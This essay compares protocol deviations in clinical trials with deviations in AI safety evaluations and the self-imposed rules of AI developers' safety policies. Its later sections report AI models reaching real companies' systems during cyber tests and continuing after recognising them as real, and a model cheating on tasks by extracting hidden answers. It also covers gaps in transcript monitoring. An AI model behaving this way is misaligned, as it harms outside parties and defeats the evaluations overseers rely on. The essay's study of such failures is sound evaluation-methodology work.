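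| Phase | Share of the 187 protocols | Mean deviations per protocol | Share of participants, as Tufts calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One quarter | 8.7 | 15.3% |
| II | 39% | 75.3 | 30.0% |
| III | 36% | 118.5 | 32.8% |

Phase II and III cancer trials averaged 108.8 deviations, compared with 91.9 in other trials. Tufts reported that deviations affected 47% of participants in the cancer trials, nearly double the share in other trials. Trials with more hospitals, countries and endpoints were also more likely to have a high number of deviations.

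Few trials were close to these averages. The standard deviation was between 1.7 and 2 times the mean, so a few trials with very large totals probably pull the average up. The companies also chose which protocols to submit, and the figures combine important and minor deviations.

The last column needs even more caution, because Getz and colleagues derived the share of people affected from the total numbers of participants and deviations instead of counting them. Those totals can't show whether 100 deviations happened to 100 people or to 20. *Data quality in an HIV vaccine efficacy clinical trial in South Africa* gives an actual count from one large trial. The trial's 14 sites enrolled 5,407 people and reported 4,074 deviations, or 75 for every 100 participants, but only 2,687 people, about half, had at least one. The sites were also slow to notice deviations, taking a median of 31 days.

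Deviations seem to be becoming more common. Getz's slides in *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), from a meeting of CTTI, a partnership founded by the FDA and Duke University, give a mean of 104 deviations per pivotal trial in 2015 and 119 in 2020. Pivotal trials are the ones a company mainly relies on for approval. In January 2026, the interviewer in Clinical Leader's *Endpoints, Procedures, And Deviations Are On The Rise* (2026) said that the Tufts average had more than doubled.

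The increase could have happened without hospitals becoming more careless. The same slides show that the average pivotal phase III trial grew from 187 procedures and 597 participants in 2015 to 301 procedures and 737 participants in 2025. If those are the procedures planned for each participant, staff now carry out about twice as many per trial, so deviations could double with no change in the error rate. Recording may also have improved. Getz told Clinical Leader that companies had historically not captured these data well.

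Deviation totals depend heavily on who reports them. *An Audit of Protocol Deviations Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee* examined 1,387 studies at an Indian hospital and found that only 73 (5%) had reported any deviation. Drug companies sponsored 9% of the studies but accounted for 402 of the 447 reported deviations. Government-sponsored studies, with 3,595 participants, reported three. The difference is probably because the companies had monitors and the other sponsors did not, rather than because government researchers were far more careful.

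### What journal articles leave out

A company's report to the regulator should describe every important deviation, but doctors mostly read journal articles, which are far shorter. To check what these articles contain, Sweetman and Doig took 20 consecutive trials from each of four leading medical journals, the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*, starting in May 2009. They looked for five types of "violation", which they defined as a preventable departure from the protocol that wasn't necessary for a patient's safety. A report counted as explicit if it gave enough detail to identify the violation's type and cause.

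| Type of violation | Articles with an explicit report | Articles with no mention |
|---|---|---|
| Participants not complying | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Errors in data collection | 21.3% | 60.0% |
| Errors in giving the treatment | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| Enrolling the wrong people | 12.5% | 78.8% |
| Errors in randomisation | 8.8% | 90.0% |

None of the 80 articles reported explicitly on all five types, and 26 (32%) did so on none. Mistakes by participants were reported most often and mistakes in randomisation least often. Some of the articles that reported nothing may describe trials in which nothing went wrong, but a reader can't tell which.

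Among the 54 trials that gave explicit figures, 16 had a violation rate above 10%, a level that the statistician Stuart Pocock had called excessive in a textbook. But there is no agreed limit. Sweetman and Doig mention two sepsis trials in which evaluation committees found violations in 15.6% and 24.9% of patients without calling either figure excessive.

Of the 57 articles that presented intention-to-treat results, 8 mentioned enrolment errors, compared with 9 of the other 23. Perhaps authors who include every participant in the analysis see no need to report which ones were enrolled by mistake. But Sweetman and Doig tested many such associations in only 80 articles, and some will have appeared by chance. They also found more complete reporting in larger and longer trials, which may have had more errors to report or better systems for recording them.

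A later paper, *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in patients with HIV*, scored trials of HIV drugs on the same five types and found an overall reporting rate of 28.7%, close to the 29.8% for Sweetman and Doig's articles. Reporting of participants' compliance improved over the years and exceeded 80% in the most recent period, but reporting of errors in enrolment, randomisation and treatment stayed below 25% throughout.

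Articles also contain undisclosed departures from protocols. *From protocol to published report* cites a Cochrane review which found that published trials often differ from their protocols or registry entries, including in the primary outcome. A company could measure five outcomes and make the most favourable one the primary outcome after seeing the data, even if every nurse and patient followed the protocol.

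Most journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist for trial reports. Sweetman and Doig wanted CONSORT to explicitly require authors to report each type of violation. The 2025 revision calls for reporting how the treatment was actually delivered and how well participants adhered to it, which covers part of what they wanted.

### When FDA inspectors have found serious faults

An author may leave out a late visit to save space, but leaving out faults that a regulator judged serious enough to act on is harder to excuse. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Seife (2015) looked for articles about trials with such faults.

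Seife and his journalism students at New York University reviewed FDA documents dated between 1998 and 2013. They found 421 inspections that had received the FDA's most severe classification, "official action indicated". The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that the team could identify only 101. Of these, 68 had led to publications, and the team could link 57 of the published trials to a specific fault. Inspectors had found protocol violations in 42 of the 57 (74%) and false information in 22 (39%).

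The 57 trials produced 78 articles. Two readers searched the articles for any acknowledgement of the inspectors' findings and found it in only three (4%). Seife found no later correction or retraction that dealt with the faults. Of the 78 articles, 59 appeared at least six months after the inspection, so timing does not explain the omissions. Inspectors usually give the investigator a list of problems within a day, but an article's lead author may work at another hospital and depend on the sponsor to pass the list on.

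Some of the omissions involve serious harm or fraud. An article on a stem-cell treatment for poor circulation in the legs reported that all patients had noticed major improvements in the treated leg. According to an FDA document, one of them had a foot amputated two weeks after the treatment. In a cancer trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but no article from that trial mentions the fraud or the cause of death.

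The article on RECORD 4, the rivaroxaban trial that the FDA had judged unreliable, does not mention the agency's findings either. The article continued to influence other research. In June 2015, Prescrire, a French journal on medicines, found that six systematic reviews and 86 articles in a medical database had cited it.

It can be hard to tell whether such faults change a result. In a large trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, one Chinese site had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site's data, the drug's reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant. When analysts also excluded 23 other suspect Chinese sites, the reduction became significant again. Readers would want to know that the result was this close to the threshold for significance, but the published articles used the full data and did not discuss the problem.

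Seife's 4% can't be taken as an estimate for all trials, because the team could study only cases in which the FDA had happened to leave a name visible. An inspection also usually concerns one site among many. Some authors may have removed the bad data without saying so, which would protect the result but leave readers unaware of the fault. Seife also accepts that not every violation belongs in an article. But even if there was a good reason for the omission in several of the 75 articles that didn't mention violations, the large majority of articles in this sample gave readers no information about what the FDA had found.

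The FDA does not usually tell journals about these inspections, and it withholds the names of trials as confidential commercial information. The agency responded to the study by saying it was committed to making its compliance and enforcement work more transparent, according to Science Friday's *Medical Fraud Missing From Public Record*.

### The MDMA trials

In a more recent case, a journal eventually acted. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), an American non-profit, sponsored trials of MDMA (ecstasy) combined with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Its drug-development company later became Lykos Therapeutics.

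One of the early phase II trials, MP4, took place in Vancouver. In 2019 MAPS announced that a therapist there had become sexually involved with a participant while she was still enrolled. Video of her treatment sessions that later became public also showed her two therapists restraining her and lying beside her.

On 10 August 2024, the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three articles that pooled MP4's data with data from other phase II trials. It had published the first in 2019. The journal cited protocol violations at the MP4 site that amounted to unethical conduct. It said the authors had confirmed that they knew of the violations when they submitted the articles, but had neither told the journal nor removed the site's data. It also said they had not fully declared their competing interests.

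Authors objected to the retractions. Lykos said the FDA and Health Canada had been told about the violations, but conceded that the journal had not. The company thought the articles were still scientifically sound and that a correction would have been enough. The disagreement is partly about what a retraction is for. One site contributed only a few of the participants, so removing them might have changed the pooled results very little. But the journal also complained that the authors had concealed something they knew, and recalculating the results would not address that.

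The FDA's decision came a day before the retractions and concerned different trials. Lykos had sought approval based on two phase III trials, neither of them MP4. In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The agency's staff had pointed out that most participants could tell whether they had received MDMA, which undermines blinding. The staff also objected that investigators had not recorded effects they considered positive, such as euphoria, which the FDA needed to judge the risk of abuse. On 9 August the FDA declined to approve the drug, saying that limitations in the data prevented it from concluding that the drug was safe and effective. According to Lykos, the agency asked for another phase III trial.

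The FDA therefore did not cite the misconduct in Vancouver as its reason for refusing to approve MDMA, and the journal did not rule on whether the drug works.

If Lykos's account is right, regulators had the information about MP4 while readers of the three articles did not, for five years in the case of the earliest article. Reporting a violation to a regulator may not inform anyone else, because the regulator may keep the report confidential and the journal may never ask. In 2015, Seife had proposed that the FDA note every inspection with official action in the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register, and that journals require authors to disclose adverse inspection findings, as they already do with conflicts of interest. The journal requirement would not have revealed the MP4 violations unless journals also asked about violations that the sponsor had found itself.

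## What counts as a deviation in an AI evaluation

The AI developer in the opening example moved its release date forward, and its staff gave the model three attempts at each practice network. The evaluation protocol required ten, so the smaller number of attempts is a deviation. It is an important one because it could reverse the result.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of breaking into each of the ten hardest networks on a single attempt, and a network counts as entered if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of entering a given network is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, with ten attempts, and 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, with three. The model would cross the developer's threshold, entry into more than half of the ten networks, 99.8% of the time with the planned ten attempts per network, but only about 35% of the time with three.

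### Nine elements of an evaluation protocol

ICH's basic definition of a deviation applies to AI testing almost unchanged, with the evaluation protocol replacing the trial protocol. Its definition of an important deviation needs more adjustment because it covers both the reliability of the data and the protection of trial participants, and most AI tests have no participants. The people at risk are outsiders, such as the owner of a real computer system that the model reaches by mistake, or the public if a faulty test leads to the release of a dangerous model. An important deviation in an AI evaluation is therefore one that might significantly affect the reliability of the result or anyone's safety.

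The table applies the basic definition to the fictitious hacking test, with one possible departure for each element of the plan.

| Element | What the plan requires | A possible departure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final checkpoint | Staff test a checkpoint from three weeks earlier | Misses abilities that later training added |
| Elicitation | Two weeks of work on instructions and tools | Staff stop after three days | Score too low |
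| Attempts | Ten per network | Staff allow three | Score too low |
| Computing budget | Four hours of computing per attempt | A wrong setting ends each attempt after one hour | Score too low |
| Tools | A command line and five hacking programs | One program fails to install and nobody notices | Score too low |
| Isolation | No internet connection | A connection stays open | Danger to real systems; score may be invalid |
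| Scoring | A program checks for the secret file, and a person reads the log of every success | Nobody reads the logs | Score too high if the model found a shortcut |
| Timing | All results arrive before the release decision | The last results arrive after release | Leadership decides without them |
| Threshold | Entry into more than half of the ten hardest networks | After the model enters six, staff raise the line to seven | The model seems to fall short of the threshold |

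Most of these departures make the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. In an ordinary drug trial, careless work tends to hide a treatment's benefit, which gives the sponsor a reason to be careful. A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive, because careless testing tends to make the model look safe. A test for dangerous abilities therefore resembles a non-inferiority trial, where carelessness also favours the sponsor.

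### Weak plans, corrections and new policies

If the protocol had allowed only three attempts from the start, the staff would have followed it perfectly and still had a 65% chance of missing the danger. A record of deviations would not reveal this weakness in the protocol.

An AI evaluation can be weak even when everyone follows its plan. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered an unreleased system, "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Staff could have run all of those tests as planned. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. The evaluator METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*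 criticised the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases the remedy is a better method, which the developer can adopt for the next test.

Testers also find mistakes in their tasks. If three of the forty practice networks turn out to contain no secret file, the model can't succeed at them, and removing them corrects the benchmark. This is an ordinary amendment if the testers do it before testing starts. It is riskier once they have seen the scores, because they might look for faults only in the networks the model entered, so they should then publish the score with and without the three networks.

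Developers sometimes correct the report instead of the test. Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Six days later, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit is part of the computing budget. If the plan set a limit of a million tokens and the staff ignored it, the test had a deviation, but if the plan never set a limit, only the write-up was wrong. Readers would need the original plan to tell which happened, because the correction is the same in both cases.

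Model versions can also get mixed up. Anthropic noted in the changelog of its system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that an item "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6", the previous leading model.

A change of policy is a separate case, because it can change whether a model crosses a threshold even when nobody departs from the test plan. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of the revisions changed the threshold for models that automate AI research. Under the July version, a model would not cross this threshold if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. A score that crossed the threshold in June might therefore fall short of it in July. Readers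 who compare two models need to know which version of the policy applied to each.

### Anthropic's shortfalls in 2024

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy after the first year. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that the company completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests omitted standard elicitation techniques. It was also unclear where staff should note changes to the policy's provisional tests.

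Anthropic gave a fuller account in the policy itself, which a monitoring service quotes in ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026). The policy adds that Anthropic's tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". This buffer was a safety margin, meant to ensure that tests gave warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous ability. It was measured in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

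Anthropic considered all of these shortfalls to pose minimal risk, but they are quite different. Being three days late on a three-month schedule is like a patient's visit falling just outside its scheduled window. The company said it used the time to improve the tests, and the delay probably did little harm.

The missing elicitation techniques matter more. They included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. Leaving them out can only be expected to lower the score. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it might have obtained "slightly better" performance with them, but that its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. That may well be right, but the estimated distance depends partly on how hard the testers tried. Repeating the affected tests with the missing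 techniques would be the best way to check.

The buffer is a problem with the test plan itself, which did not meet the policy's requirement. Staff could have followed the plan exactly and the problem would remain. Similarly, a trial sponsor can break the GCP rules even when every hospital follows its protocol. An AI developer that checked only whether staff had followed their test plans would miss this kind of fault.

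### What Anthropic has disclosed since

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found errors in its training, monitoring and security processes, as well as in evaluation, while developing Mythos Preview. It did not believe the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but thought the same standard of rigour would be too low for more capable models.

An error in training can affect later tests. Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something. Rewarding or penalising that reasoning during training could teach the model to hide it, so Anthropic tries to avoid doing so. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company rewarded or penalised reasoning by accident in a fraction of training runs. An evaluator who relies on the reasoning would want to know this even if the evaluation itself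 went to plan.

Anthropic has also changed a published conclusion. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that a safeguard against biological misuse had been missing from platforms on which contractors chat with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but it revised February's risk assessment from "very low" to "low". Although the fault was in a safeguard and not in a test, correcting the conclusion that depended on the faulty assumption is a good model for both.

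Outsiders have alleged departures from Anthropic's policy that the company did not list. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this discussion came late because Anthropic's launch partners received Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026. That depends on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as deploying it publicly, which the policy could have settled by defining "publicly deploy". The post concedes that the details matter little for catastrophic risk, except as evidence of whether the company can follow a checklist.

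### The isolation failures of 2026

The most serious known deviations of 2026 were failures to isolate tests from the internet. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, runs hacking tests for several AI developers. In each test, the model has to find secret information in a fictional company's simulated network. The plan for the affected tests was to give the model no internet access, but in some of them it had access, and models from several developers reached the systems of real companies.

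Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it had no internet connection, but neither company had checked this. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular also admitted a second error, in which the name of a fictional company overlapped with a real internet domain.

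Anthropic did not notice the incidents at the time and began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Two of the affected organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed anything either. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

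The dates for Anthropic and Google, which makes the Gemini models, are as follows.

| | Tests took place | Developer learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July, through its own review | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google | May | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests before Google did. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regarded the breaches at all four companies as a single issue and told the companies about it in late July. Anthropic says it found its own incidents first and notified Irregular on 27 July. The two accounts are compatible if Irregular then checked its tests for other customers, though neither company has said that this happened.

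A fault at one supplier therefore affected at least four developers, and each decided separately when to tell the public. Anthropic took about a week from its first discovery. Google confirmed its incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. By then, Google had known about them for about seven weeks.

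Google said that the three affected organisations had been informed, that no damage had occurred, and that the model stopped when it determined that the systems were real. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* adds that Google saw no need for public disclosure, because the model's safety mechanisms had worked and its behaviour was not misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). But a test designed to be sealed was still open, which is a deviation even if the model does nothing wrong. The European Medicines Agency likewise judges a breach separately from anything that limits the damage later.

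Anthropic's figures also show why nobody found the problem by chance. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in six of them, about one run in 23,500. Before July, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over. A random 10% sample of these runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. The reviewer would then still have had to recognise the problem. Checking the connection before the test would have been much easier, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to do so before every evaluation.

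The results of these tests may be unreliable too. In some runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target before it turned to real targets. If the simulated target was unreachable, a score of zero is no evidence that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic now also wants testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable.

### When the model misbehaves

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model can itself break the rules of its test. Its behaviour is normally part of the result, because evaluators run the test to observe it. But its behaviour can also cause a deviation, for example if the model breaks out of the isolation that the plan requires. Three cases from 2026 show the possible combinations.

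| Case | Planned internet access | Departure from planned isolation? | The model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | None | Yes, caused by the models | A result, and the cause of the deviation |
| Irregular's tests | None | Yes, caused by people | A result, under conditions nobody planned |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK AI Security Institute test | Yes | No | A result |

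In the British test, the institute gave the model internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. Staff may have needed better safeguards, but the access was planned.

A single event may need entries in both the deviation log and the results. A developer that makes only one entry can choose the more convenient explanation, blaming a faulty test setup to protect the model's reputation or blaming the model to protect the people who ran the test.

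On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. On 31 August, it still blamed poor operational security, but added two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task.

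The deviation is hard to separate from the models' behaviour here because it influenced that behaviour. The instructions falsely stated that the models had no internet connection, which partly explains why they treated a real system as part of the exercise. But in the four runs with the most serious effects, Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, and the model carried on. An internal research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. The false statement can't fully explain that difference, although three unplanned incidents are too few to compare models. Anthropic has since asked testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction remains valid even if the connection is open.

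### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also break the rules of a single task without endangering anyone. METR encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human.

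GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
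|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The same runs can give different time horizons depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a group of long tasks 20 times. It succeeds honestly in six runs, fails honestly in six and cheats in eight. Its success rate is 6 out of 20 (30%) if cheating counts as failure, 6 out of 12 (50%) if the evaluator discards those runs, and 14 out of 20 (70%) if cheating counts as success. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%, these tasks are longer than its horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second, and shorter than it under the third.

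In the terms of ICH's addendum on estimands, a run in which the model cheats is an intercurrent event. METR's staff followed their method when the model cheated, so they did not deviate from it. They would have deviated if they had replaced the standard rule after seeing the numbers and published only the new figure.

METR's standard rule, the addendum's "composite" approach, is sensible if the question is how often the model completes a task properly. But evaluators of dangerous abilities want to know what the model *could* do, and a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure may be too low. Counting cheats as successes may make the figure too high, because finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that a model can do the work.

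Discarding the runs has the same weakness as leaving patients who stopped taking their tablets out of a trial's analysis. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, the remaining runs make it look better than it is. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

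The addendum's "hypothetical" approach would suit the question best. It would estimate how the model would have done if it could not cheat. An AI evaluator can close the loophole and run the same model again, whereas a doctor cannot repeat the same twelve weeks with a patient. But the model may find another loophole, and METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the new runs would not be exactly comparable with earlier ones.

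METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the general trend in AI abilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That was reasonable, but it made an outside evaluation depend more on the developer's own data. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions.

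### Is a late change an amendment or an excuse?

Readers can recognise a changed rule only if they can see the old one, so some researchers register their plans publicly before they start. Hong and colleagues did this for a randomised trial, published in February 2026, that tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology. The participants were people, so the clinical categories fit the trial closely. For example, if someone in the group without AI help had secretly used a chatbot, both the deviation and the question of how to analyse it would have been familiar from clinical trials.

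Safety frameworks are public too, and developers revise them often. In a clinical trial, an amendment does not excuse what staff did under the earlier version. The same rule helps resolve a dispute about Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter measures at higher levels. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that in October 2024 Anthropic had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to give early warning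 of those capabilities, and that these tests were still missing.

The dates support Anthropic. According to the changelog in its policy, Anthropic dropped the commitment on 31 March 2025 because it would add unnecessary complexity. The release came in May, when the old rule no longer applied, so the change was an amendment.

Obsolete's criticism of how Anthropic told the public about the change was stronger. The main version history on the company's website did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did, as Obsolete acknowledged in an update to its article. A hospital that receives an amended protocol shouldn't have to compare two documents to find the important change.

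Approval is also weaker than in a trial, where an ethics committee can refuse an amendment. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy "at any time" and pointed to a defined process in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up as an independent body, but does not need its agreement.

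Anthropic made another change even closer to the release. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users. That reasoning may be sound, but a company that changes a requirement shortly before it first has to meet it should expect people to ask whether it could have met the old one.

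Anthropic has adopted a similar test. In its current policy, it promises to try not to weaken its safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check whether it published the change before the requirement applied, whether it gave a reason, and whether it had already missed the target.

Anthropic's 2024 policy revision should be judged separately from the shortfalls that came before it. Anthropic had already missed its three-month testing deadline and failed to design one set of tests for the sixfold buffer. It then extended the interval to six months and dropped the buffer. It explained that frequent testing had left less time to develop better tests, and that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Both may be good reasons for new rules, but they don't make the earlier shortfalls compliant,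 and Anthropic did not claim that they did. It reported the shortfalls alongside the changes, as a trial sponsor should.

By contrast, Anthropic made the February 2026 rewrite in anticipation of a problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the earlier commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable regardless of what competitors did. The company argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections might set the pace, but said this situation had not yet arisen. If that is right, the change excused no existing breach, but it could later allow Anthropic to do things that would have broken the old policy.

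Anthropic made a more basic change in 2024, when it stopped using tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new risks. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post, objected that employees would now design the tests as well as run them.

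Both arguments have merit, and a developer can address both by keeping the framework flexible and writing a protocol for each test just before it begins.

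## What AI developers must record and report today

If the fictitious developer's staff give the model three attempts at each network instead of ten, they probably don't have to tell anyone outside the company. Current laws and company policies mostly cover breaches of the developer's published safety framework and incidents that harm or could harm someone. A shortened test breaches the framework only if the framework specifies how long the test should be, which frameworks seldom do.

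The existing duties also differ in force. Some are legal requirements, while others are public promises that a developer can withdraw or internal rules that outsiders cannot enforce.

### How Anthropic handles a report of noncompliance

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". In it, the company promises to maintain a process for staff to report possible breaches. A separate noncompliance policy, which Anthropic issued in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, contains the details.

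Employees can choose between at least two recipients for a complaint, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Employees may report anonymously through an outside service called NAVEX, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. AIWI adds that research partners and evaluation organisations also seem able to use the channel, so an outside tester who noticed an open internet connection might be able to report it there.

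Once a report arrives, Anthropic promises to do the following:

1. Investigate promptly.
2. Take proportionate corrective action if the investigation substantiates the report.
3. Document the report and the findings.
4. Update the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, including those it could not substantiate.
5. Notify the board promptly if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

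In the last case, Anthropic "may" also tell the public. It sets no specific deadline for any of these steps, and none of them involves a regulator. The company also promises that people who report will be protected from retaliation.

The February revision added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). An informal inquiry does not count as a report, and Anthropic's promises to investigate, keep a record and update the board apply to reports. Suppose a tester asks a colleague on the safety team whether three attempts are enough, and the colleague says yes. Unless somebody files a report, the board may never hear about the shortened test.

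A hospital has to log every deviation, while Anthropic's process starts only when an employee suspects a breach and is willing to report it formally. It is reasonable to let people ask questions without starting an investigation, since many worries turn out to be misunderstandings.

The policy also covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that it isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. The Responsible Scaling Policy no longer prescribes particular tests, so giving a model too few attempts would not break a specific rule. An employee could argue that doing so conflicted with Anthropic's general promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but that would be a matter of opinion.

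Anthropic had more requirements to measure its testing against in 2024, when it published where that testing had fallen short. It said it had started to track gaps in elicitation systematically and needed a better process for tracking its compliance. A complete record of these gaps would be similar to a clinical trial's log of protocol deviations, but only an internal rule would require Anthropic to keep it, and the company did not promise to publish it.

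### Risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each one describes the dangers the company has considered, its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Under the current policy, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards as a risk report describes them or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report.

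This is the closest the policy comes to clinical deviation reporting, but it applies to safeguards, not tests. It would cover the biological filter that was missing from contractors' chat platforms, but not a hacking test with three attempts, unless the test was part of a safeguard.

The schedule is slow by clinical standards. The information in a risk report may be up to 30 days old at publication, and the next report may appear six months later. If a safeguard fails the day after the first report's cutoff, Anthropic can wait about seven months to tell the public without breaking its promise.

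The company also has to discuss any goals it failed to meet in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety improvements. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to build an automated method for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's filters by 1 January 2027. The company recorded it as complete on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Keeping the original entry lets readers compare the result with the earlier promise, and doing the same for test plans would be just as useful.

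Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 has a chapter on changes to the company's policy since the previous report. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of part of the risk assessment. A model may spot errors that people miss, but its review does not replace one by someone outside the company.

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. In a full review, outside experts see a version with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

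In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the risk reports but object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They write that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" because it must obtain an independent review only under narrow conditions.

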